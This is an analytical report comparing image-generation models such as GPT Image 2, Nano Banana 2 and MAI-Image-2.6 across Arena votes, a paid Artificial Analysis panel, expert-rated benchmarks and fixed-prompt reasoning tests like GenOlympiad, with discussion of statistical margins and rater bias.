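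GPT Image 2's lead became much smaller in August. xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 joined Arena on 7 August, and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 joined on 10 August. Arena ranked MAI-Image-2.6 second in text to image at 1,336 and Grok Imagine Image 2.0 third at 1,316. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over version 2.5, and 91 points in text rendering. Microsoft made that gain in eleven weeks, while GPT Image 2 stayed where it was. GPT Image 2's lead was down to 45 points, and the top of the board was about as close as it had been in February.

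The order was reversed in single-image editing, where xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 was second at 1,439 and MAI-Image-2.6 third at 1,420. GPT Image 2's 24-point lead over xAI's model gave it an expected win rate of 53%. Arena marked the xAI score as preliminary, so the true gap could have been slightly different. Arena also tested xAI's model at its low setting, and a higher setting might have eliminated the gap.

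### GPT Image 2.5 takes first place

GPT Image 2 lost the lead to OpenAI's own GPT Image 2.5, which came out on 8 September in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* that OpenAI recommends Sunburst for precise editing and Flare for fast everyday images, which suggests that Sunburst is the stronger version.

Early reports put Sunburst 40 points ahead in text to image, 59 in single-image editing and 81 in multi-image editing. If those leads are over GPT Image 2, they correspond to expected win rates of 56%, 58% and 61%. So the improvement was largest in editing, as expected from OpenAI's advice. After further voting, Arena still had Sunburst 72 points above GPT Image 2 in multi-image editing on 16 November. Artificial Analysis also ranked both versions of GPT Image 2.5 above GPT Image 2 in text to image.

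### The November tables

The scores below come from Arena's multi-image editing board for 16 November and its text-to-image tables for 3D imaging (21 November) and art (29 November). A dash means the model was not in the top 15.

| Model | Multi-image editing | 3D imaging | Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1,527 | 1,413 | 1,422 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | – | 1,414 | 1,418 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 1,475 | 1,384 | 1,391 |
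| MAI-Image-2.7 | 1,458 | 1,367 | 1,376 |
| GPT Image 2 | 1,455 | 1,365 | 1,375 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare | 1,442 | 1,349 | 1,372 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 1,432 | 1,305 | 1,274 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | – | 1,296 | 1,331 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1,372 | 1,259 | – |

GPT Image 2 was fourth in multi-image editing and fifth in two of the seven text-to-image categories. Its overall text-to-image rank was probably similar, but two categories aren't enough to confirm that, and category scores can't be compared with the overall scores from the summer.

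MAI-Image-2.7 is the only model from another company above GPT Image 2 in these tables. Its lead of one to three points is effectively a tie, since GPT Image 2's own score in May had a margin of ±5 even with about 60,000 votes. Microsoft had been 45 points behind in text to image in August, but caught up in about three months.

GPT Image 2.6's results against GPT Image 2 differed by version. Flare, whose predecessor OpenAI recommended for speed, trailed GPT Image 2 by 13 points in multi-image editing, 16 in 3D imaging and three in art. Sunburst led GPT Image 2 by 49 points in 3D imaging and 43 in art. Sunburst wasn't among the top 15 in multi-image editing, most likely because Arena hadn't listed it there yet, since such a strong model was unlikely to score below the 1,346 points of the model in 15th place.

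Sunburst 2.6 also did no better than Sunburst 2.5, scoring one point higher in 3D imaging and four points lower in art. Flare 2.6 scored 19 to 35 points lower than Flare 2.5. Test settings may explain part of this. Arena tested both versions of GPT Image 2.6 at medium quality but lists no setting for GPT Image 2.5, so the newer models may have used less computation per picture.

Google responded with Nano Banana 2.1, which trailed GPT Image 2 by margins that varied widely by task. In multi-image editing, it scored 60 points higher than Nano Banana 2 and 23 points lower than GPT Image 2, so it would win about 47 votes in 100 against GPT Image 2. It trailed GPT Image 2 by 60 points in 3D imaging and by 101 in art, where it would win 36 votes in 100.

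The best evidence for Nano Banana 2.1's overall text-to-image score is the autumn table on which Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI tied for fourth place. The Microsoft and SpaceXAI scores nearly match those of MAI-Image-2.6 and Grok Imagine Image 2.0 in August, so this is probably the overall board, and the Google entry, at 1,325, is probably Nano Banana 2.1. If so, Google had cut GPT Image 2's overall lead from 115 points in June to about 55.

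A model's rank can fall sharply even when its score barely changes. Nano Banana 2 was second in multi-image editing on launch day, with 1,374 points, and tenth in November, with 1,372.

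## The recruited panel at Artificial Analysis

Arena's visitors write their own prompts and vote when they choose, whereas Artificial Analysis supplies the prompts and, by late September 2026, was recruiting voters through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. These voters were less impressed by GPT Image 2 than Arena's were. On 29 September, GPT Image 2 was third in text to image, behind OpenAI's two newer models, but fifth in image editing, only 14 points ahead of Nano Banana 2.

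### Prompts and settings

Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes the rules as of 23 November 2026, and the September leaderboards may have used a slightly earlier version. The firm sorts its text-to-image prompts by purpose and by the skill they test. The ten purposes include advertising, film, app design and office work such as charts and slides. The nine skills include lettering, layout, human anatomy and physics. Every combination of purpose and skill counts equally towards the rating, whereas on Arena the mix depends on what visitors want.

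All the prompts are in English, and the firm replaces some of them every month. To decide which to drop, it checks how often the higher-rated model in each pair wins on each prompt. If higher-rated models do no better than chance, the prompt isn't separating strong models from weak ones and may be removed. Regular replacement also makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test.

The example prompts Artificial Analysis showed on its site in September vary a lot in difficulty. One is for a picture of friends laughing over street tacos at dusk. Another is for a white dashboard and includes details a voter could check one by one: two exact font sizes, a fully justified header above a left-aligned subheader, and a faint diagonal logo that partly covers the scrollbar.

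The November rules encourage this kind of checking. Voters see short hints beside each pair explaining what the prompt is testing, and they must spend a minimum time on each picture before voting. The firm also randomises which picture appears on the left.

Artificial Analysis tests editing by pairing each instruction with a source image and asking for a specific change that leaves everything else alone. It plans a separate benchmark for new pictures based on reference images. Its editing test is therefore closest to Arena's single-image editing board.

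Artificial Analysis tests GPT Image 2 at high quality, while Arena uses medium. The firm generates one square picture per prompt, normally at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so the model gets no benefit from its ability to make larger images. Because many people judge the same picture, 15,000 votes are not 15,000 independent tests, and the firm acknowledges that its margins of error may be slightly too narrow as a result.

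### From public votes to a panel

Artificial Analysis, like Arena, started with public voters. Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*, the 2024 post that introduced the site, cites more than 45,000 preferences from visitors, who could get a personal ranking of the models after 30 votes. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis still attributed its text-to-image ratings to "blind user votes".

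Artificial Analysis changed its description of where the ratings come from in September. *Comparaciones de modelos de imagen*, the Spanish version of its model comparison page, still had the old description on 7 September. By 29 September, its *Image Editing Leaderboard* attributed the ratings to the Prolific panel, plus public votes from before 1 January 2026. GPT Image 2 came out almost four months after that cut-off, so all 13,948 of its editing votes must have come from the panel.

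The text-to-image board followed the same rule. In late September, Artificial Analysis' Japanese comparison page, *画像モデルの比較*, applied it to both generation and editing models. By 23 November, the firm had apparently dropped the old public votes as well. According to its method page, which mentions only private evaluators, it counts only votes on the current set of prompts.

It is less clear when the panel began voting. The cut-off date suggests early 2026, but the firm could have recruited people later and thrown out several months of public votes. The number of votes doesn't settle this, because a panel can vote quickly. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst had 17,423 editing votes on 29 September, three weeks after its release.

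Artificial Analysis hasn't explained why it made the change. A likely reason is quality control, since the firm says it screens and verifies each evaluator, which is hard to do with anonymous visitors. A closed panel is also harder for a model's fans or developers to infiltrate. But the firm doesn't publish the panelists' ages, countries or experience with design, so there is no reason to assume the panel represents the general public or professional users.

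### Text-to-image results

In June, GPT Image 2 led the text-to-image board with 1,339 points from 11,488 comparisons. Its predecessor, GPT Image 1.5, tied for second at 1,265 with HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, from the Chinese company HiDream.ai. Google's Nano Banana 2 was fourth at 1,255. GPT Image 2 therefore had an expected win rate of 60% against each of the two runners-up and 62% against Nano Banana 2.

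GPT Image 2 probably held first place until OpenAI replaced it with GPT Image 2.5. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* (2026) puts Microsoft's model second on 4 September, most likely behind GPT Image 2. A week later, both versions of GPT Image 2.5 were on top, according to an Artificial Analysis post included in 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026).

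The table shows selected ratings from both boards on 29 September. The percentages are GPT Image 2's expected win rates against each model.

| Model | Text to image | GPT Image 2 wins | Editing | GPT Image 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1,195 | 47% | 1,181 | 42% |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 1,189 | 47% | 1,162 | 44% |
| GPT Image 2 | 1,171 | – | 1,122 | – |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1,153 | 53% | 1,106 | 52% |
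| MAI-Image-2.6 | 1,148 | 53% | 1,135 | 48% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1,124 | 57% | 1,108 | 52% |
| Muse Image | 1,112 | 58% | 1,117 | 51% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,105 | 59% | 1,102 | 53% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,100 | 60% | 1,099 | 53% |

GPT Image 2's text-to-image rating is based on 15,249 votes and has a margin of ±9. Artificial Analysis listed third as its only plausible rank. It led Grok Imagine Image 2.0, the highest-rated model from another company, by only 18 points. Nano Banana 2 ranked sixth, ahead of Google's more expensive Nano Banana Pro, which ranked eleventh.

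The June and September ratings are on different scales. In September the firm fixed an open model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1,000 points and measured all the others against it. The models' scores changed by different amounts, which the new scale alone would not cause. Nano Banana 2 lost 131 points and GPT Image 2 lost 168, while HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 lost 245 and fell to 28th place. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image fell from fifth to 48th.

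Luck in the early votes can't explain falls this large. HiDream's June rating came from more than 4,000 comparisons, according to 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026), a Chinese news report. That many votes should give a margin of error of roughly 10 points, yet the model went from 10 points above Nano Banana 2 to 104 below it. The new voters, new prompts or both must have changed the ranking substantially.

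By late November, GPT Image 2's rating had risen to 1,197, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT Image 2 (high) Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis*. In the meantime, the firm had updated its calculation and removed models that were out of date or had too few votes, so the rise doesn't mean that people had come to like GPT Image 2's pictures more.

### Editing results

Artificial Analysis almost certainly had not ranked GPT Image 2 for editing at launch. On 8 May, 17 days after the release, the firm's *Image Editing Leaderboard* had GPT Image 1.5 first at 1,270 points, Nano Banana Pro second at 1,250 and Nano Banana 2 third at 1,243. GPT Image 2 wasn't in the top five. Fifth place had 1,223 points, so if GPT Image 2 had been listed, it would have been at least 47 points below GPT Image 1.5, but in September it was 20 points above it.

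It is unclear whether GPT Image 2 ever led the editing board. It wasn't leading by 4 September, when Microsoft AI reported that MAI-Image-2.6, announced on 10 August, was in first place. GPT Image 2.5 had not yet come out.

On 29 September, GPT Image 2 was fifth at 1,122 ±8. The two GPT Image 2.5 models were clearly ahead, and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 led it by 13 points. The faster MAI-Image-2.6-Flash scored 1,125, a difference within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis gave GPT Image 2 a range of fourth to sixth place and Nano Banana 2 a range of seventh to twelfth. GPT Image 2 was therefore probably better than Nano Banana 2, but only slightly.

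The editing scale also moved between May and September, but much more evenly than the text-to-image scale. The seven models with known ratings for both dates all fell by between 135 and 168 points. Most of the drop probably came from the new zero point. Nano Banana 2 fell the least, and so went from 27 points behind GPT Image 1.5 to six points ahead.

### How the leads compare with Arena's

The next table compares GPT Image 2's leads at Artificial Analysis with its leads on Arena at the closest available dates. Arena's editing figures come from its single-image board. A minus sign means GPT Image 2 was behind.

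| Task and rival | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Text to image, Nano Banana 2 | 115 points, 66% (3 June) | 84 points, 62% (June) |
| Text to image, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 65 points, 59% (10 August) | 18 points, 53% (29 September) |
| Text to image, MAI-Image-2.6 | 45 points, 56% (10 August) | 23 points, 53% (29 September) |
| Editing, Nano Banana 2 | 80 points, 61% (22 May) | 14 points, 52% (29 September) |
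| Editing, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 24 points, 53% (mid-August) | 16 points, 52% (29 September) |
| Editing, MAI-Image-2.6 | 43 points, 56% (mid-August) | −13 points, 48% (29 September) |

GPT Image 2 did worse at Artificial Analysis than on Arena in every row. The dates differ by up to four months, but that probably matters little, because its Arena scores barely moved over the summer. Microsoft AI's post also shows the two sites' rankings differing on the same day, 4 September, when MAI-Image-2.6 was second in editing on Arena but first at Artificial Analysis.

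In text to image, the Artificial Analysis panel found smaller gaps than Arena's visitors did between the leading models generally, not just between GPT Image 2 and its rivals. MAI-Image-2.6 led Nano Banana 2 by 67 points in Arena's summer scores and by 24 in the panel's September scores. Microsoft's model gained 79 points on Arena and 45 with the panel between versions 2.5 and 2.6.

In editing, by contrast, MAI-Image-2.6 led Nano Banana 2 by similar margins on Arena (33 points) and at Artificial Analysis (27 points), but GPT Image 2's lead over Nano Banana 2 was 80 points on Arena and only 14 at Artificial Analysis. Something about the Artificial Analysis test put GPT Image 2 at a particular disadvantage.

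### Why the lead is smaller

The quality setting is the easiest explanation to rule out, because GPT Image 2's higher setting at Artificial Analysis should, if anything, have increased its lead. At launch, Arena's highest-ranked Google entry in text to image had web search, but the Nano Banana 2 entry at Artificial Analysis isn't labelled as having it. Settings may matter more for Grok Imagine Image 2.0, since Arena tested its editing at the low setting. The fixed picture size could also have slightly lowered GPT Image 2's results on prompts with small lettering.

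In text to image, the change of voters is the best explanation for at least part of the difference. GPT Image 2's lead over Nano Banana 2 at Artificial Analysis fell from 84 points in June to 47 in September, while the firm was changing how it described its voters. GPT Image 1.5 also went from 10 points ahead of Nano Banana 2 to 19 behind. People who seek out a voting site may like OpenAI's style more, or recognise it better, than paid voters do. Arena's results fit this explanation, since GPT Image 2's text-to-image lead there roughly halved in May, when Arena began to reflect its "full user base".

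Voters can't fully explain the difference, though. The lead at Artificial Analysis was already 31 points smaller than at Arena in June, when the firm still credited its ratings to the public. The firm may also have changed its prompts over the summer, and outsiders can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the voters.

Careless voting by paid participants is a less convincing explanation. Random votes shrink every gap, but more than half of the panel's votes would have to be random, on top of any random voting on Arena, to turn Arena's 66% win rate against Nano Banana 2 into the panel's 57%. That is hard to believe because the firm screened the participants. Random votes would also have shrunk Microsoft's editing lead over Google, which stayed about the same.

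The mix of prompts probably doesn't explain the text-to-image result either. Lettering and layout make up two of the nine equally weighted skills, and GPT Image 2 had improved most over its predecessor in lettering on Arena. If anything, a larger share of these prompts should have helped it.

For editing, the instructions are a more likely explanation. Artificial Analysis wants a model to change one thing and leave the rest of the picture alone. If someone asks for a new price on a poster, a model that also tidies the background and sharpens the faces may produce a more attractive poster, which an Arena visitor might well vote for. A panel member whose hint says to check the lettering and who compares the result with the original could prefer a plainer edit. This would explain why GPT Image 2 lost so much ground while the gap between Microsoft and Google hardly changed, but only if GPT Image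 2 makes unwanted changes more often than its rivals do. The votes record only which picture people preferred, so they can't show whether unwanted changes affected the choice.

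## Ratings by professional annotators and image makers

Professionals' ratings on a scale can show how much better one picture is than another, and in what respects, which votes can't. In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had expert reviewers rate 18 image models from 1 to 10 in five areas. GPT Image 2 came first in all five and scored 9.10 overall, ahead of Nano Banana 2 at 8.71 and Nano Banana Pro at 8.63. The reviewers agreed with Arena's voters that GPT Image 2 was first, but they put Google's models close behind. Everypixel, a company that sells AI image services, ran a smaller blind test of GPT Image 2 against real photographs and found no clear advantage for either. It didn't include any of Google's models.

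### Prompts and raters

Li and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts, half of them short and half long, each in a Chinese and an English version. Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.2, produced the first drafts from a checklist of 56 specific skills. Professional artists then rewrote weak drafts and threw out any that were trivial, ambiguous or unlikely to separate good models from bad ones. The skills fall into five areas:

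- **Quality:** realism, detail and resolution.
- **Aesthetics:** composition, colour, lighting, anatomy, emotional expression and control of style.
- **Alignment:** prompt adherence, including the right objects, actions and layout.
- **Real-world fidelity:** accurate objects, animals and information graphics, along with fairness and safety.
- **Creative generation:** lettering, design work, storytelling and imagination.

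The benchmark used two rounds of human rating. In the first, 80 annotators with art-academy degrees in photography, directing or fine arts labelled pictures to train a model judge. They didn't know which model had made each picture, and they followed a written rubric for each skill. At least three annotators scored each picture, then reviewed one another's scores.

The 9.10 comes from the second round, in which senior reviewers gave each picture a single score per area. Li and colleagues describe this round without giving the number of reviewers or saying whether they also worked blind. Their description of the first round doesn't include how often the annotators agreed. Agreement would need to be measured before the annotators saw one another's scores, since people often move towards their colleagues' opinions.

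### A small lead in every area

| Area | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | GPT Image 1.5 | Lead over Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 9.48 | 8.87 | 8.79 | 7.37 | 0.61 |
| Aesthetics | 9.19 | 8.67 | 8.65 | 7.46 | 0.52 |
| Alignment | 8.96 | 8.76 | 8.65 | 7.64 | 0.20 |
| Real-world fidelity | 8.80 | 8.64 | 8.45 | 7.29 | 0.16 |
| Creative generation | 8.78 | 8.48 | 8.46 | 7.25 | 0.30 |
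| Overall | 9.10 | 8.71 | 8.63 | 7.43 | 0.39 |

GPT Image 2's lead over Nano Banana 2 was widest in quality and narrowest in real-world fidelity. The reviewers also rated the two models close in alignment, or how well they followed prompts. Most of GPT Image 2's advantage was in how its pictures looked, which could help explain its large lead with Arena's voters.

The differences between areas are less certain than the overall order. For each of the four models in the table, the five scores are within 0.7 points of one another, while the overall scores of all 18 models range from 2.40 to 9.10. Good models may be good at everything, or a reviewer who is impressed by a picture's lighting may also be generous about its accuracy, a bias psychologists call the halo effect.

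Li and colleagues published no margins of error for these scores. If the scores for each model's pictures had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 1,000 pictures per model would give a margin of about ±0.13 on the difference between two models. The overall lead of 0.39 would be well outside that margin, and the 0.16 lead in fidelity would be just outside it. This calculation covers only chance variation in the prompts and pictures. If the reviewers shared a preference for OpenAI's style, adding more prompts wouldn't correct for it.

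The biggest surprise in the table is that the expert reviewers put GPT Image 1.5 behind Nano Banana 2 by 1.28 points, although public voters had rated the two about equally. In the expert ratings, GPT Image 2 led GPT Image 1.5 by 1.67 points but Nano Banana 2 by only 0.39. On Arena at launch, its leads over the two models were almost the same.

One possible reason is GPT Image 1.5's tendency to give pictures a yellowish tint, which trained viewers might find especially irritating. But the tint can't explain the model's low alignment score unless the halo effect influenced that score too.

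### Alibaba's stake in the result

Li and colleagues work for Alibaba, which competes with both OpenAI and Google. Any bias from this should have helped Alibaba, yet its best entry, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, came fifth with 6.99, more than two points behind GPT Image 2. This makes GPT Image 2's first place more convincing than if OpenAI had reported it.

Alibaba has no obvious reason to prefer OpenAI to Google, but the way it designed the benchmark could still have affected which ranked higher. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro is unusually good at lettering, so a benchmark with a lot of lettering would inflate its score, along with GPT Image 2's. Drafting prompts with one of OpenAI's language models might also have helped OpenAI's image model, if the two respond to similar wording.

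The human scores give some evidence that GPT Image 2's overall lead over Nano Banana 2 doesn't depend on lettering. Lettering falls under creative generation, where GPT Image 2 led by 0.30, less than its overall lead, so removing that area would leave it slightly further ahead.

The researchers' list of tested models doesn't give quality settings, which makes it harder to compare these results with Arena's or Artificial Analysis'.

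### The model judge's scores

Experts can't score every new model, so Li and colleagues also built a model judge, Q-Judger, that others can run themselves. They started with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and trained it on more than 130,000 pictures that the human annotators had labelled. It scores a picture in three steps:

1. For each of the 56 skills, it chooses fail, pass or excel, or marks the skill as not applicable.
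2. A fail becomes 0 points, a pass 60 and an excel 100.
3. The software averages the points for related skills, then for each area, and finally across the areas.

A model whose pictures always passed but never excelled would score 60. With Chinese prompts, GPT Image 2 scored 64.69 and Nano Banana 2 scored 59.82. With English prompts, GPT Image 2 scored 65.23, and GPT Image 1.5 moved into second place at 60.42, ahead of Nano Banana 2 at 59.59.

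Q-Judger and the human reviewers both ranked GPT Image 2 first in every area, but their scores differed on where it was strongest. The table shows GPT Image 2's lead over Nano Banana 2. The human scores run from 1 to 10 and Q-Judger's from 0 to 100, so only the pattern within each column can be compared.

| Area | Human reviewers | Q-Judger, Chinese prompts | Q-Judger, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
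| Quality | 0.61 | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| Aesthetics | 0.52 | 6.45 | 5.85 |
| Alignment | 0.20 | 3.45 | 4.67 |
| Real-world fidelity | 0.16 | 3.10 | 4.74 |
| Creative generation | 0.30 | 8.18 | 10.85 |
| Overall | 0.39 | 4.87 | 5.64 |

The human reviewers saw the widest gap in quality, where Q-Judger's gap was narrowest with English prompts. Q-Judger's widest gap in both languages was in creative generation. This could be because the checklist has separate entries for lettering, graphic design and storyboards. GPT Image 2 scored above 90 for graphic design and for game design, and a reviewer giving a single score for creative generation might not reward each of those successes separately.

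The checklist's score for real-world fidelity also understates the gap in world knowledge, because it combines world knowledge with fairness and safety, where nearly every model scored about 60. On world knowledge alone, with Chinese prompts, GPT Image 2 scored 53.33 and Nano Banana 2 scored 45.61. That 7.72-point gap is more than twice the gap for real-world fidelity as a whole.

Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.92 between Q-Judger and the human reviewers for Chinese prompts, and 0.90 for English ones. These figures measure how similarly the two ranked the models. They don't measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the formula is

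1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For the 18 models and the Chinese prompts, the squared differences add up to 74, which gives 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The figure is high partly because the test includes some very weak models, which are easy to place below the strong ones.

The formula also doesn't account for the size of the gaps between models. The human reviewers rated GPT Image 1.5 far below Nano Banana Pro, while Q-Judger put it 0.20 points ahead with Chinese prompts. This large disagreement adds only 2 to the total of 74 because the two models just swapped third and fourth place. Q-Judger therefore predicts the reviewers' order fairly well but is a poor guide to how far apart they rated the leading models.

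The reviewers' and Q-Judger's ratings also differ on anatomy. GPT Image 2 had Q-Judger's highest score of the 18 models for anatomical accuracy, but it was only 20.9. Since each passing picture earns at least 60 points, Q-Judger must have found a clear defect in at least 65% of the relevant pictures. That is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' score of 9.19 for aesthetics, which includes anatomy. Either the reviewers overlooked or forgave a lot of bad hands, or Q-Judger is much too strict about them. The second seems more likely, because current vision models have difficulty spotting subtle anatomical errors.

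The scores of 64.69 and 59.82 also appear in *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 paper that compares a new open image model with 14 commercial ones. Chen and colleagues say they generally took other models' results from earlier reports, and their figures for GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 on Chinese prompts match the Alibaba paper's to the second decimal place. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence rather than two separate tests of GPT Image 2.

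### GPT Image 2 against real photographs

In Everypixel's August test, 13 professionals who produce images for a living made 863 blind choices between pairs of pictures (Rebules, 2026, *Best AI Image Models 2026*, published in the company's own journal). The pictures showed 48 commercial scenes and came from GPT Image 2, Alibaba's Qwen Image 2, a small model called FLUX.2 Klein 9B, and real photography.

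GPT Image 2 ranked above the real photographs when Everypixel combined all the comparisons, but there was no statistically clear winner when the two were compared directly. When the professionals judged which picture looked more plausible as a photograph, they chose the real one 51.7% of the time, and the confidence interval included 50%.

A model can lead the combined ranking without winning its direct comparison, because the ranking also uses results against other opponents. As an invented example, suppose GPT Image 2 beat Qwen Image 2 in 80% of their comparisons, while photographs beat Qwen Image 2 in 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those results alone would predict that GPT Image 2 beats photographs 63% of the time, even if the two split their direct comparisons evenly. The direct comparison is better evidence of whether GPT Image 2 can match a photograph, because it doesn't depend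 on how either did against Qwen Image 2.

The panel was too small to detect a slight difference. Four contestants make six pairings, so an even split would give each pairing about 144 judgments and a margin of roughly ±8 percentage points. Everypixel would have needed about 3,300 judgments for that pairing to distinguish 51.7% from 50%. The real margin was probably wider, because each professional averaged about 66 choices and choices by the same person aren't fully independent.

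A near-tie with photographs is less remarkable in 2026 than it sounds. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Das found that US adults were barely better than chance at spotting images from models released since 2025, down from about 71% accuracy with early versions of the image generator Midjourney. Everypixel found that even professionals, who should be harder to fool, had no clear preference for the real photograph.

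Everypixel sells access to GPT Image 2, Qwen Image 2 and the Nano Banana models, so it has no strong reason to favour one of them. It does benefit if customers believe that AI pictures can replace photographs, or that they need several models. Rebules says the test doesn't show GPT Image 2 beating photography, but does recommend using several models.

The article suggests Nano Banana 2 for quick drafts and Nano Banana Pro for work that needs consistency. Those recommendations come from separate reviews, so Everypixel's blind test doesn't show whether professionals would choose GPT Image 2 over either model.

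### Four reviewers and a crowd scene

In May, Everypixel had tested whether a client could use GPT Image 2's pictures without further editing. For its *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark* (2026), a creative director, an art director, a designer and a photographer independently scored 34 pictures that the model had made, mostly at high quality. They gave each picture six scores out of 10. The averages ranged from 9.3 for practical value to 9.8 for prompt adherence and realism of style.

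Everypixel didn't score any other model alongside GPT Image 2, so the 9.8 can't show a lead over Google's models. It also can't be compared with the 8.96 for alignment in Alibaba's benchmark, which used different prompts and reviewers.

The reviewers' comments are more informative than the averages because they cover details that matter in paid work and that a casual voter could miss. The reviewers praised small lettering on a laptop screen, reflections on a perfume bottle and the fine parallel lines of a building's facade. The designer complained that people in the background of a Tokyo market looked almost identical and walked in the same direction, and that some had distorted faces.

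Everypixel judged nine of its 13 categories ready to use without editing. Under its published rule, a picture qualified if at least three of the four reviewers scored its practical value at 8 or higher. A neon portrait and a space station met that standard, but Everypixel labelled them "mixed", so the count of nine doesn't follow from the rule alone.

The Tokyo market picture had the lowest average, 6.9, and Everypixel concluded that GPT Image 2 fails reliably at crowds. But the picture ranked last only because the designer gave it 1 out of 10 on all six criteria. The other three reviewers' scores average about 8.9, higher than the space station's 8.7. The designer wasn't alone in having doubts, though, since only one of the four reviewers considered the market picture ready for use.

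## Benchmarks with fixed prompts and checkable answers

Instead of relying on viewers' votes or expert scores, researchers can give every model the same prompts and check each picture against conditions written beforehand. GPT Image 2 has a mixed record in these tests. It came first in one test of dense lettering and one of spatial judgement, but neither included Nano Banana Pro. In two harder tests of reasoning from October 2026, it finished well behind Nano Banana Pro and slightly behind Nano Banana 2.

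### From a prompt to a score

OpenRouter, which sells access to many AI models, has a public gallery that includes a prompt for a wine glass filled to the brim. Image models have often drawn the glass only partly full, probably because most photographs of wine show it that way. Anyone can check the result at a glance, but one picture is little evidence of how reliably a model follows instructions.

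Benchmarks use hundreds of prompts, and a model usually marks the results. Older benchmarks have become too easy. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) notes that scores on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and small counts, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. Chen and colleagues no longer treat GenEval as main evidence of a model's quality, partly because its rankings can differ a lot from people's preferences.

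Hu and colleagues, who work at the Australian National University and the design company Canva, responded with 801 prompts that leading models usually fail. One of them asks for 23 dice that add up to 131. The scoring works as follows:

1. A model judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice and whether their top faces are clearly visible. If any answer is no, the picture scores zero.
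2. The judge locates each die, and the software draws a box around it. The judge then checks that the boxes are in the right places. If they aren't, it tries again.
3. The software records the number on each die. A short script counts the boxes and adds up the numbers.
4. The script compares the results with the two hard conditions, 23 dice and a total of 131.

Suppose a picture has 23 dice that add up to 120, which meets only one of the task's two conditions. Its strict score is 0, because a picture must meet every hard condition to score 100. The relaxed score gives weighted partial credit, so this picture would get 50 if the two conditions counted equally. A model's overall strict score is the percentage of its scored tasks in which it met every hard condition.

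The dice prompt is harder than it looks. Twenty-three sixes make 138, only seven more than the required total, so at least 16 of the dice must show a six. If a model draws a natural-looking scatter of dice, they will total around 80.

### Nano Banana Pro's lead in GenOlympiad

GenOlympiad has nine types of task. The table gives strict scores, except in the last row.

| Type of task | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana Pro | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst |
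|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text under constraints, such as 12 lines that all end in "-ation" | 20.8 | 41.5 | 19.5 | 30.4 |
| Scenes that defy common sense, such as a team celebrating its defeat | 14.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 23.0 |
| Symbols, such as circuits, molecules and sheet music | 17.5 | 25.6 | 6.6 | 20.5 |
| World knowledge, such as flags and time differences | 5.4 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 6.8 |
| Physics, such as gravity and optics | 6.1 | 13.1 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
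| Large counts, angles and instrument readings | 5.2 | 17.1 | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| Perspective and 3D shapes | 10.1 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 18.4 |
| Hidden calculations, such as the dice | 5.6 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 6.5 |
| Consistency across a picture, such as a character's clothes in a comic | 8.8 | 24.4 | 15.9 | 9.8 |
| **Overall, strict** | 10.2 | 23.9 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| **Overall, relaxed** | 23.4 | 40.0 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

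Nano Banana Pro beat GPT Image 2 on every type of task. The gap was widest for hidden calculations and was close to zero for perspective and 3D shapes.

GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 were much closer. Nano Banana 2's strict score was 2.2 points higher, but with about 800 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is roughly ±3 points, so the lead may be due to chance. GPT Image 2 was better with symbols, while Nano Banana 2 was better at hidden calculations, world knowledge and consistency.

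The way Hu and colleagues chose their tasks put GPT Image 2 at a disadvantage. They tested candidate tasks on five image models and discarded those that proved too easy. The five included GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 but not Nano Banana Pro, so a task was more likely to be discarded if GPT Image 2 solved it, while Nano Banana Pro's successes had no effect. The researchers generated new images for the final scores, but acknowledge that the filter may still have lowered the five models' scores. They also gave the AI that proposed the tasks handwritten examples to guide it, each chosen to show a typical GPT Image 2 failure.

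The fairer comparison is between Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 2.5, because neither was used in the filtering. Nano Banana Pro still led by nine points, well outside the margin of error, and GPT Image 2.5 scored about the same in a second run, at 14.2. Google's model is therefore probably better than OpenAI's at this kind of task, but its 13.7-point lead over GPT Image 2 probably overstates the difference.

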